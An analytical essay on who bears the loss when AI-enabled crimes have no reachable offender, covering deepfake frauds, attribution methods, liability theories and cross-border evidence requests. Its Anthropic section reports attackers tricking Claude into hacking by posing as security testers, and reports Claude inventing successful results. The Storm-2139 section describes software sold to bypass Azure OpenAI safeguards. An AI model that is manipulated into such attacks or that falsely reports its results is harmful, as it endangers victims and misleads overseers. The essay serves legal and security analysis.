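# Accountability for AI-enabled harm when the perpetrators cannot be attributed

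## When a crime committed with AI has no reachable offender

Accountability for AI-enabled harm concerns who answers for a crime committed with an AI system, and who pays for it. Usually the offender does both. This fails when police cannot find the offender, or when they can but nobody can arrest them, sue them or make them pay. Part of the problem is attribution, which means linking a harmful act to the machine, account, person or organisation behind it, with a stated degree of confidence. If the offender is unreachable, the victim bears the loss unless a court or legislature shifts it to someone else. The obvious candidates are the companies whose models, servers and payment services the offender used.

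### The Arup fraud

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK, about a secret transaction. He then joined a video conference with people he thought were the finance chief and other colleagues. A senior police officer said everyone else on the call was fake (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). Over about a week the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to five bank accounts, according to the police account in the South China Morning Post.

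The fraudsters used AI to make deepfakes, synthetic video or audio that imitates a real person, but the fraud was otherwise familiar. In the Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to legislators from June 2024, the security secretary said police believed the fraudsters had pre-recorded the meeting using public video clips and voice recordings of the finance chief. The people on screen would therefore have been unable to answer questions. The fraudster gave the instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. Arup says the fraud also involved fake signatures. Its chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that the criminals had not compromised any of the company's systems.

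Police had made no arrests by early February 2024. In May Arup confirmed that it was the victim (Fortune, 2024), and the case was still under investigation in late June. That December the Hong Kong government's *Regulation of productions involving artificial intelligence technologies* counted three deepfake frauds between January and November 2024. It described only one as detected, an October case against a different group that led to 27 arrests. *Deepfake Detection Failure*, an episode of the podcast Behind the Scams about Arup, concluded that reporting had not clearly established any prosecution or full recovery of the money. A podcast is weak evidence that neither happened, but the official statements are consistent with its conclusion.

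Police described how the fraudsters made the Arup video but did not publicly name a program, so the tools are as hard to identify as the people who used them. The program need not have been sophisticated. Greig used open-source software to make a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes, though it was not very convincing. According to The Record, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime also found more than ten deepfake software providers on Telegram that sold specifically to criminal groups in Southeast Asia. The Arup fakes could have come from open-source software, a specialist seller or an ordinary commercial product.

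### Who could bear the loss

Six parties could end up paying for a fraud like this one:

- the offender, who took the money and owes it back;
- the victim, here Arup;
- the developer, the organisation that trained the model and released it as a service or as downloadable weights (the model's trained parameters);
- the app maker, who built a usable product around the model, such as a face-swapping program;
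- the host, a company that runs models for others, rents out computing power or distributes model files;
- the bank, which may be the one that sent the money or one that held a receiving account.

Hosts and banks are intermediaries, meaning third parties whose services the offender needs. So are social media platforms and payment firms.

As far as the public accounts show, the victim paid. Arup (2024) put the fraud and its associated costs at £25.4 million. A year later, the company said the incident had been resolved, and it booked no exceptional item for it, according to Building's *Accounts show firm has shelled out more than £43m on cost-cutting*. "Resolved" could mean that an insurer paid, that the company recovered money, or only that it had no further costs.

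How much a victim loses depends heavily on how soon it reports the fraud. In March 2025 an employee in Singapore joined a Zoom call with a deepfaked chief executive and sent more than US$499,000 from his company's HSBC account. Most of the money was then moved to accounts in Hong Kong. When the scammers asked for another US$1.4 million the next day, he became suspicious and alerted the bank. The Singapore Police Force (2025) and its Hong Kong counterpart recovered over S$670,000, roughly the whole sum. Arup, by contrast, reported its case to police only after all 15 transfers had been made.

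Days matter because a victim in Hong Kong who reports quickly may find the money still in the first receiving account, according to Chambers' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2026*. Police recommend that the bank file a suspicious transaction report, and the city's financial intelligence unit can then issue a letter that freezes the funds. Once the money has moved on, police will often need a warrant for the first bank's records to learn who held the second account. The law firm Dorsey adds that fraudsters favour Hong Kong because they can easily send money to mainland China, where recovery is much harder and perhaps impossible.

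Banks can be victims too. Voice cloning and a false WhatsApp identity reportedly helped trigger US$108 million in transfers from Fideuram, an Italian private bank. About €36 million was still unrecovered when IBTimes UK published *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026).

### Four kinds of unreachable offender

People who say nobody can attribute an AI crime may mean any of four things, two of which are not really about attribution.

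The offender in the Arup case is unknown. Police have five bank accounts and a series of messages, but have not publicly named a suspect.

In other cases, the victim knows the offender only as an online persona. The UK has made it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes of people without their consent, and police there have investigated images that users made with Grok, the chatbot available on the social network X. Police struggled to identify or prosecute suspects in several cases, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (2026), and victims said that X had not answered their requests. Some of the users were anonymous or overseas. An account still gives police a lead, because the company that runs the platform may hold an email address or login records for it, but progress depends heavily on whether the company hands them over. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught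 Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) lists platform data, anonymity and borders among the obstacles to prosecution.

An offender may also be known but live under a government that will not hand them over. The clearest examples come from conventional hacking. In 2018 the US Justice Department announced charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, over the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware. He has never stood trial, and better forensics would not change that, because investigators already believe they know who did it.

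An offender who is abroad may still be within reach. US prosecutors have charged three people with using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers and taking about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) reports that police arrested two of them in Spain and detained the third in the UK, and that extradition requests are pending. No court has convicted any of the three on these charges, and lawyers for one of them deny the allegations. The alleged method was close to the one used in the Arup fraud, but this case has defendants in custody.

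Last, police may catch an offender who is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court would award. This is common among money mules, the people whose bank accounts carry the proceeds. *Hong Kong police arrest 71 over stooge accounts* (Ma) describes a two-week crackdown covering 69 cases and more than HK$214 million in losses. The largest case was a HK$134 million fraud in which criminals impersonated a company's chief executive. Police suspected the 71 of operating the accounts. Most people arrested in Hong Kong money laundering cases are ordinary citizens who handed over an account, according to The Standard's *HK sees 30pc surge in money laundering cases*. *Filipina jailed for 57 months in $8.7M money laundering case* (SunWebHK, 2026) reports on a case that didn't involve AI. A domestic worker who received HK$400 for sharing her identity card was sentenced to 57 months in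 prison over the laundering of HK$8.73 million, a sum that no plausible judgment against her would recover for the victims. She planned to appeal.

The case for holding someone else responsible differs between these situations. Where offenders expect to stay anonymous or under a government's protection, the threat of punishment does little to deter them, so arguably pressure on intermediaries should take its place. With the mule, the criminal courts handled the case but compensation is still missing, so an argument for making a bank or a developer pay has to rest mostly on the need for compensation.

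### When no human did wrong

All four situations involve a person who meant to commit a crime. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks by itself, can cause the same damage when nobody meant to commit one. AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems, and if nobody told the agent to do it, there may be no offender to look for. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for criminal lawyers, describes the result as real victims and real damage with "no obvious person to punish".

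The guide's nearest precedent is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. They instead charged the backup driver, who investigators had found was distracted by a streaming device.

In the Arup case, someone clearly committed a crime, but the offender has not been found. With a stray agent, the company that ran it is often easy to find, and the dispute is over whether anyone there did anything wrong. A rule designed for one of these cases may work poorly for the other.

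### The kinds of liability

A court needs a legal ground for moving a loss from one party to another. Four matter most here.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. For example, a shopkeeper who leaves a spill on the floor pays when a customer slips on it and breaks a wrist.

Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant was careless, so a demolition firm whose explosives crack a neighbour's wall must pay for the damage no matter how good its precautions were.

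Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for injuries from a defective product. For example, a carmaker pays for burns when a badly placed fuel tank ignites in a minor collision. Product liability overlaps with both of the grounds above, because courts usually apply strict liability to manufacturing flaws, while many American courts judge design flaws by something close to reasonable care.

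Secondary liability is liability for helping, enabling or failing to stop a wrong that someone else committed, as when a getaway driver is held liable for the robbery. It is usually called gatekeeper liability when the law imposes it on a party because that party could have blocked the wrong by withholding its service, as a bank can by refusing a transfer.

Secondary liability may suit a company whose tool a stranger misused, but US prosecutors must generally show that the defendant meant the crime to succeed. Just Security compares two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, edited prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. The charge was technically a primary offence, but it required a similar intent. FedEx, the delivery company, allegedly kept shipping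 for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as other customers. The government dropped that case four days into the trial. The US Supreme Court applied a similar standard in a civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), holding that aiding and abetting under the Antiterrorism Act requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

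By that measure, the developer of a general-purpose voice model resembles FedEx. The Telegram sellers who market deepfake software to criminal groups look much more like Backpage, but they may be about as hard to reach as their customers.

### How sure is sure enough

A criminal court convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. A civil court in the United States, England or Hong Kong ordinarily decides whether the claim is more likely true than not. An intelligence assessment, by contrast, is an analyst's judgement meant to inform a decision, and it may rest on intercepted messages or informants that no judge will examine. US intelligence agencies use a fixed vocabulary for such judgements, in which "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 per cent, and they state their confidence in the underlying evidence separately.

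If the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that a particular man controlled the account behind a fraud, an intelligence agency can report that he likely did, and a government might impose sanctions on him. A civil court could order him to pay if the evidence is admissible and persuades the judge to the same degree, but a criminal court should acquit him. So when officials publicly attribute an attack to someone, that doesn't establish that any court could act on it.

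Attribution is also a problem in claims against developers, because a victim ordinarily has to prove, to the civil standard, that the developer's model made the fake. On the public facts, Arup could identify neither the fraudster nor the tool, so shifting liability to developers would still have left it unable to say which developer to sue. The receiving banks can be identified, however, because every transfer names them.

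### The question

Does weak enforcement against offenders justify moving liability to others, and if so, to which others?

The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, the first year it counted them, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). When the offender can't be reached, leaving the law unchanged is not neutral, because it makes the victim pay for the loss, and the victim usually has no more connection to the criminal than the developer does.

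But the offender's inability to pay does not mean that the developer should pay instead. Victims can often prevent the loss themselves. Heaton argues that the $129 million fraud worked because the companies' payment processes let a convincing voice authorise a transfer, and that reimbursing every such company would weaken its incentive to fix those processes. The other parties differ in how much they could have known or done. A bank can see a payment and sometimes stop it. A host can close the account of a customer who rents its machines. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot observe how people use their copies.

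## How investigators trace an attack to a person, and what AI changes

Investigators usually attribute an attack in four steps: from technical traces to a machine, from the machine to an account or online persona, from the persona to a person, and from that person to whoever ordered or paid for the attack. They can get stuck at any step, as police apparently did in the Arup fraud.

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, rather than the technical problem people often take it to be, which forensic evidence either solves or doesn't. The uncertainty is reduced on three levels: tactical (how the attack worked), operational (what the attacker was doing and what kind of attacker that suggests) and strategic (who was responsible and why). The paper argues that "attribution is what states make of it", since the answer depends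 partly on how much time, skill and secret intelligence a government devotes to the case. A state is likely to devote far more to an attack on the Olympics than to one company's lost transfers, so two equally traceable attacks can have very different outcomes.

### From traces to a machine

An intrusion leaves traces on the victim's systems. Investigators may find the malware, the web domains it contacted, and the IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections) that the commands came from. Any of these can lead to a particular server.

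Offenders tend to reuse their servers because replacing them takes time and money. This lets investigators connect attacks that looked separate. Microsoft's list of its operations against cybercrime, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, includes a June 2026 case in which two kinds of malware, Amadey and StealC, relied on the same infrastructure. Different criminals had developed them, so the overlap was evidence of cooperation.

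The server used in an attack often belongs to someone other than the attacker. A service called RedVDS rented cheap, disposable virtual computers to fraudsters, and Microsoft connects it to about US$70 million in reported American fraud losses since March 2025. Tracing a phishing email to one of those machines led investigators to the rental service rather than the fraudster. Other attackers work through hijacked computers, so tracing the attack leads to another victim.

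Analysts also compare the malware from different attacks. Programmers reuse their own code, so two programs with the same unusual routine may have the same author. But Cisco Talos, a security research group, points out that two groups may have taken code from the same source, and that one group may copy another's features to mislead analysts.

### The planted clues in Olympic Destroyer

At the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware now known as Olympic Destroyer temporarily paralysed IT systems before the opening ceremony and shut down display monitors, according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018).

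Researchers soon had several suspects. Parts of the code resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group. Other evidence suggested Fancy Bear, which most analysts believe the Russian government sponsors, and a firm specialising in code reuse found links to China, as SecurityWeek reported. The security company Recorded Future concluded within days that the similarities had produced "many leads but no conclusive attribution". It added in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) that someone might have mixed the clues on purpose.

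The best clue was a Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools write into a finished program to record which tools built it. Kaspersky's researchers, writing on the company's Securelist blog, thought the similar code was only a weak link to Lazarus, but the header exactly matched one in earlier Lazarus malware. They then found that the header didn't match the rest of the program, and concluded that the attackers had copied it from the Lazarus samples. A second version of the malware, uploaded to a scanning service from France on the day of the ceremony, supported that conclusion.

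A clue helps identify a suspect only if it is more likely to appear when that suspect is guilty than when someone else is. The header's exact match looked like strong evidence against Lazarus because it was unlikely to be a coincidence. But someone framing Lazarus would also have produced an exact match, so once framing was plausible, the match became weak evidence. The mismatch between the header and the rest of the program was better evidence, since it's hard to see why anyone would plant it.

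Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk was certain that the attackers had planted the fake header but said he did not know who they were, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over a series of attacks including this one. Getting from the code to named people had taken more than two and a half years and the resources of a government.

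### From the machine to a person

A company that rents out servers usually keeps a customer record for each one, with an email address, login times and payment details. These can identify the account that controlled the machine, though police may wait a long time for them if the company is abroad.

The account may be fake or stolen. Storm-1152, an operation based in Vietnam, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals, including an extortion group. The person who opened such an account is not the person who used it in an attack.

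Investigators can also trace payments. A bank transfer identifies an account holder, although in fraud cases that person is often a money mule. Cryptocurrency moves on a public ledger, so anyone can follow coins from one address to the next, but the addresses have no names attached. Investigators typically learn a name when the coins reach an exchange that has checked its customers' identities. They can sometimes recover the money without learning a name. Mealey's *Forfeiture Order Issued In Suit Over Alleged North Korean ‘Cryptocurrency Heist’* (2026) reports that a US judge ordered the forfeiture of frozen cryptocurrency that North Korean hackers had allegedly stolen. It was a default judgment, which a court gives when nobody appears to defend the claim.

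Investigators often link an online persona to a real person because the offender made a mistake, such as using a criminal nickname on a personal account or logging in to criminal and personal accounts from the same device. The FBI's case against Park Jin Hyok, the North Korean programmer charged over the Sony and WannaCry attacks, relied heavily on connections between accounts in his own name and accounts under an alias that the hackers had used. Informants can also provide a name, as can rivals and former partners, some of whom will have a grudge. Several people may share one nickname, so even if investigators correctly identify one of them, that person may not have carried out a particular attack.

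### From the person to a sponsor

To show that someone acted for a government or a company, investigators look at who employed and paid them, what instructions they received and whom they attacked. Prosecutors alleged that Park worked for a front company for the North Korean government. Such direct evidence is rarely public. More often, analysts infer the connection from patterns in the attacks, such as targets that would interest a particular intelligence agency or hackers who work office hours in a particular time zone.

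Patterns like these are weaker evidence. People in the same time zone keep similar hours, and a criminal gang may steal from the same companies that interest a spy agency. A private contractor may work for a state on some days and for itself on others. Governments sometimes hold intercepted messages that settle the question, but publishing them would reveal how the messages were intercepted.

### How uncertainty accumulates

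Suppose investigators trace an attack to a machine, then to an account, a person and a sponsor, and are 90 per cent sure of each step if the earlier ones are right. The probability that all four are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. That would be enough for a civil court but far too low for a criminal conviction.

In a real investigation, weak server evidence hardly matters if a suspect confesses or police find the stolen files on his laptop. The figures assume that investigators have judged each step correctly, but one successful deception can make them overconfident about several steps at once. Investigators should still say which step an attribution has reached. "This account sent the commands" and "the Chinese state ordered it" are separate claims, and the second needs much more evidence.

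### What the developer of a hosted model can see

A hosted model runs on computers that belong to the developer or another company, so every request passes through that company's systems. The company may therefore hold the user's account details, payment information, IP addresses and prompts.

One well-documented example is Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a filing in a lawsuit over misuse of the service, customers must give an accurate name, location and contact details. Microsoft stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, except for approved customers who have switched off abuse monitoring. Employees can read them only if automated systems have flagged them. Police who ask about an account three months after a fraud may still learn who opened it, but the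 ordinary copy of the prompts will probably be gone.

Prompts are unusual evidence because people write them in plain language and often explain what they want. A prompt can show that its user wanted a message in the style of a particular finance director, which investigators could not learn from a server log showing that a computer connected at 10:42.

The account details may still be false. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, and Fortune (2026) reported that the users behind a Russian influence campaign got around the restriction with VPNs, services that relay a user's traffic so that websites see the relay's address. In August 2026, OpenAI reported other clues it had found in that case. One was the word "svetofor", used for Germany's former "traffic light" coalition. It means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and OpenAI thought it was probably left over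 from a machine translation. The users had also asked ChatGPT to remove wording that might reveal their Russian origin, and the request was a fairly good sign of that origin. None of these clues identified anyone by name.

### Stolen access and local models

Developer records can also lead to the wrong customer. Programs that use a hosted model identify the paying customer by sending an API key, a string of characters, with each request. In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited images. The keys turned out to be stolen, and some belonged to companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. If Microsoft had relied on the keys alone to identify who was responsible, it would have blamed the victims of the theft.

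The people making the images reached Microsoft through a relay server that belonged to the thieves. According to Microsoft, the relay software logged its users' prompts, but those logs were on the thieves' server.

Even when nothing has been stolen, the model's developer may not know who is using it. If a company builds a face-swapping app on a hosted model, the developer's customer is the app maker. The developer may see the requests, but investigators also need the app maker's records to find out who sent them.

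When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no record of it, because there is no account and the prompts never leave the machine. The site that distributed the model may have a download log, but many people download a popular model. If the offender rented the computing power, the host will have a customer record. Otherwise the best evidence is probably on the offender's computer, which police can examine only after they have found it. The rest of the investigation is unchanged. A fraudster with a local model still needs a way to contact the victim and a bank account to receive the money.

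### Why a watermark identifies the model and not the user

A watermark is a mark that software adds to AI-generated material so that others can recognise it later. Some watermarks are stored in metadata, the descriptive information attached to a file. The Azure OpenAI Service adds such a label to images, using an industry standard called C2PA. In the stolen-key case, the label on the images named the service but not the user, and the criminals' software could remove it and substitute its own metadata.

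Other watermarks are in the content itself. For text, a developer can use a secret key to divide the possible words into two halves at each point and make the model slightly prefer one half. In 200 words of unwatermarked text, about 100 would come from the preferred half. If a detector with the key counts 140, which is more than five and a half standard deviations higher, the result is extremely unlikely to be due to chance.

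In both designs the mark is the same for every user, so finding it doesn't reveal which of perhaps millions of users made the material. A developer could instead give each account its own mark, or search its stored outputs for a match. Both would identify an account at most, and that account may have been opened with fake details or accessed with a stolen key. Account-specific marks would also let the developer trace ordinary users' harmless writing. With an open-weight model, the user controls the software and doesn't have to run the part that adds the mark.

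A mark could still help a victim like Arup. If one had survived the video call, Arup would at least have known which developer to ask for records or to sue.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected a group using its coding tool to break into other organisations' networks. Group members had told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities.

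Anthropic had good evidence of what the accounts did because the commands went through its own systems. But Claude sometimes invented results, for example by reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work. An AI agent's logged claim of a successful break-in is therefore not proof, and someone has to check with the alleged victim. Anthropic also saw only the group's use of Claude, not whatever else the hackers did.

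Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence", as quoted by The Stack, to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002, but it named no individuals. Such a label means an analyst thinks the same people were behind a set of activities, and it can be useful even if no one knows who they are. A misuse report Anthropic issued in September 2026 covered dozens of such groups.

In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some reasons for attributing the campaign to China. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and the targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said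 there was other evidence he could not disclose.

The office hours are weak evidence, for the reasons above, and an impostor could imitate them. The overlaps in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but outsiders can't judge them because Anthropic didn't publish them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are details such as the attackers' tools and server addresses. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish these details so that other organisations can check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures.

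Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. That probably helps defenders in those organisations, but it does not help victims elsewhere or anyone who wants to check the attribution. Several companies independently examined the Olympic Destroyer malware, and one discovered that the best clue was a fake, but nobody outside Anthropic can examine its account logs in the same way.

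Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a different doubt. She thought it odd that a Chinese state group would choose an American model whose developer was likely to notice, when it could have built its own, and she inferred that the hackers wanted publicity. They may have, or they may have preferred the better tool and not minded losing a few accounts.

### Storm-2139

The theft of Microsoft's API keys led to the most detailed public record of how investigators traced AI misuse to individuals. The group behind the theft, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, sold access to the Azure OpenAI Service along with software for bypassing its safeguards. Customers used the service to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent, among other things.

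On 19 December 2024 (the docket date in Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024), Microsoft sued ten unidentified "John Does" in a Virginia federal court. American courts allow a plaintiff to sue unnamed defendants and add their names later. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on, and unsealed the filings in January.

The group's members then helped the investigators. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reproduces posts from a discussion board where people guessed at the defendants' identities. One claimed that a developer known as "Fiz" had leaked his own first name on two programming sites, and another linked to a LinkedIn profile. Suspected members also emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. According to The Record, Microsoft said the disruption had allowed it to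 investigate further.

By late February 2025, seven months after it discovered the thefts, Microsoft had got to different points with different people.

| Defendants | What Microsoft stated about them |
|---|---|
| Four makers or suppliers of the tools | Names, aliases and apparent homes in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam |
| One supplier | Identified, living in Illinois, but not named |
| One supplier | An alias, a website and an apparent home in Austria |
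| Four users | Aliases only |
| Three users | Apparent homes in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark |

Microsoft dropped its claims against the person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but kept the right to sue again. It had also identified a person in Florida and was preparing referrals to police in the US and elsewhere.

These are a plaintiff's allegations, and a blog post by an anonymous acquaintance would be poor evidence on its own. Still, the investigation was much more successful against the suppliers than against the users, including the four whom Microsoft accused of making abusive images. The suppliers had published code and run websites, which gave investigators more evidence. Microsoft's own list of operations includes the seizures in this case but no arrests, although it includes arrests or prison sentences in some other cases.

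A lawsuit can achieve something even when nobody has identified the defendants. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York granted a default judgment and a permanent injunction against the unknown operators of Necurs, a network of hijacked computers. Such an injunction helps a company take over criminal infrastructure, but it is of little use to someone who needs compensation, because there is still nobody to collect from.

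Microsoft was also an unusual plaintiff because it owned the systems the criminals had abused and could afford months of work by its staff and outside lawyers. The people in the images were not parties to the suit, and few of them could have run such an investigation.

### The Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* that it had banned two sets of accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior about their work, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Unlike Storm-2139's customers, they mostly did not use the model to make the harmful material.

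The reports concerned the Social Research Center, supposedly a Latin American think tank, and its fictitious leader, "Mia Clark". They covered wages, hiring and firing. OpenAI inferred that the Russians probably ran the centre, since an outside observer or an ordinary employee would not be setting its pay. Investigators seldom get such evidence of who controlled an organisation from a server or a piece of malware. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) noted that the evidence also provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

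The centre had real employees in Latin America who produced much of its research, and OpenAI believed they did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). An investigator who started from the published articles would have found these employees first and could easily have blamed the wrong people.

OpenAI did not identify a sponsor. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that it named no Russian government body. The Russian operators asked about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group, far more often than about any other Russian organisation, which might mean that they worked for it, competed with it or were curious about it. The Iranian accounts ran at least seven fake journalists, and OpenAI found almost 100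 articles under their names. OpenAI thought the activity resembled the work of a commercial firm for hire but did not name a firm or a client.

Reports to a boss are also less reliable as evidence because the writer wants to look successful. OpenAI investigated the operators' claims about their impact. There was independent evidence for some of the fakes. For example, the Bolivian government publicly denied a claim made in a fake recording of a water company employee.

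If someone had sued over that recording, the ChatGPT records might have helped to establish who was behind it, but not necessarily that an OpenAI model made it. A developer can hold the best evidence against an offender who used a different tool to make the harmful material. If developers had to pay whenever their records were relevant, they would have a reason to keep fewer records.

### Does AI make attribution harder?

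There are good reasons to think AI makes it harder to trace an attack to a person. Bad grammar and odd translations used to be clues to where a writer came from, and language models can remove most of them. Code written by a model may show less of a programmer's own style, and AI probably also makes it easier to imitate another group's style. The group in Anthropic's case relied overwhelmingly on publicly available hacking tools, which many other attackers also use, so they were little help in identifying it. AI also lets a few people do more. Klein estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI, and a smaller team has fewer members who might make a mistake or talk to the police.

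Hosted models have also given investigators a new source of evidence. A hacker's plans or a propagandist's staffing problems can now be recorded on the servers of a company that is looking for abuse, which was rare before. Investigators also use AI themselves. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse its records of the espionage campaign. In the Amadey and StealC case, Microsoft says that tools such as Copilot, its AI assistant, let its investigators find connections in minutes rather than hours or days.

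Microsoft sells Copilot, though, and finding connections between servers faster isn't the same as identifying more offenders. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, but this count doesn't show how many offenders were identified, because OpenAI can ban an account without knowing who owns it. A proper measurement would compare similar crimes committed with and without AI, and record how often investigators identified the right person and how long it took. Developers' case reports can't replace that comparison because they leave out everyone the developers failed to notice and everyone who used a local model.

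On this evidence, AI has probably made it easier to trace careless people who use hosted models through their own accounts, and harder to trace people from their writing or code. The overall effect depends on how many offenders use hosted models and how many run models themselves, and developers can count only the hosted-model users.

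## Obtaining evidence from another country

The best evidence against someone who misused a hosted model may be in the developer's records, and many of the largest developers are American. Police elsewhere generally can't compel a company in the United States to hand anything over. They can ask it to cooperate voluntarily, or ask the US government to compel it. The formal process for one state to ask another to collect evidence for a criminal case is called mutual legal assistance (MLA), and a treaty that governs it is an MLAT.

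### One request, step by step

Suppose a finance clerk in Riga sends money to fraudsters after a deepfake video call, and Latvian police trace the call's script to an account with an American AI developer. The police want to know who opened the account and what the user typed.

A Latvian prosecutor drafts the request. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2022), it typically has to identify the investigating authority, describe the facts, quote the relevant criminal law and explain how the evidence relates to the offence. Each treaty country has a central authority, usually its justice ministry, and Latvia's sends the request to the American one, the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs (OIA). The prosecutor can't send it directly to the developer or to an American prosecutor.

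OIA staff check whether the request complies with the treaty, gives enough detail to locate the evidence, and contains facts that would satisfy an American court. They also check whether there are grounds to refuse it. If anything is missing, they write back to Riga and wait for an answer. Otherwise, OIA or a federal prosecutor applies for a court order or a search warrant.

When electronic evidence needs a warrant, an FBI agent swears to the facts in the application and then serves the warrant on the company. FBI contractors review the material the company produces and remove anything the warrant doesn't cover, which takes longer if the material is extensive or in a language like Latvian. The rest goes to Riga through the two central authorities.

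### The probable cause problem

How much the prosecutor has to show depends on the kind of evidence. For bank records, the prosecutor only has to show that they are relevant. A request for account details and connection logs must give specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to the investigation. The content of communications requires a search warrant and therefore probable cause, which means reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a cautious person to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The conduct must also be a crime in both countries. This requirement is not an obstacle in fraud cases, but it can be where criminal laws differ, as they do on online speech.

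A court would probably treat prompts as content, so the Latvian police would need good grounds for believing that the user planned the fraud before they could see the prompts. But they want the prompts in order to find out whether the user planned it. If they had only a watermark identifying the developer, they couldn't even say which account to search.

In a survey for the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Criminal Division's Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021), OIA's staff said foreign officials often assume an American prosecutor can simply order a company to produce documents. Even sophisticated partners often had to supply more information at least once. Many countries could meet the standard for connection logs but not for content, so an investigator may learn who opened an account without learning what the user did with it. Staff sent some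 countries the same questions in case after case. One employee thought webinars would help, but the office wasn't able to run them.

The standard also protects people whose governments want their messages for bad reasons. Better training would reduce the delay without weakening that protection.

### How long it takes

In December 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that requests to the United States for evidence took about 10 months on average, and that some took much longer. The European Commission has long cited the same average for mutual legal assistance, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Seven days out*, an article on the EU's new evidence rules. The two figures may have a common origin, so I would not treat them as independent.

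That year Latvia's prosecutor general held a press conference to complain about American delays. OIA had generally given foreign requests the lowest priority, and some waited for years. OIA began reforms in 2015, setting up one team for electronic evidence and another for everything else, while the FBI created its own unit for foreign requests. The FBI had been taking 12 to 18 months on average to return results, but between December 2016 and May 2020 it took about four months.

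A foreign prosecutor would still have waited longer than four months. A request often contains several items, such as two accounts and an interview, and the auditors counted the FBI's time on each item separately. The four-month figure also leaves out the time spent drafting the request, OIA's legal review and any questions sent back to the requesting country.

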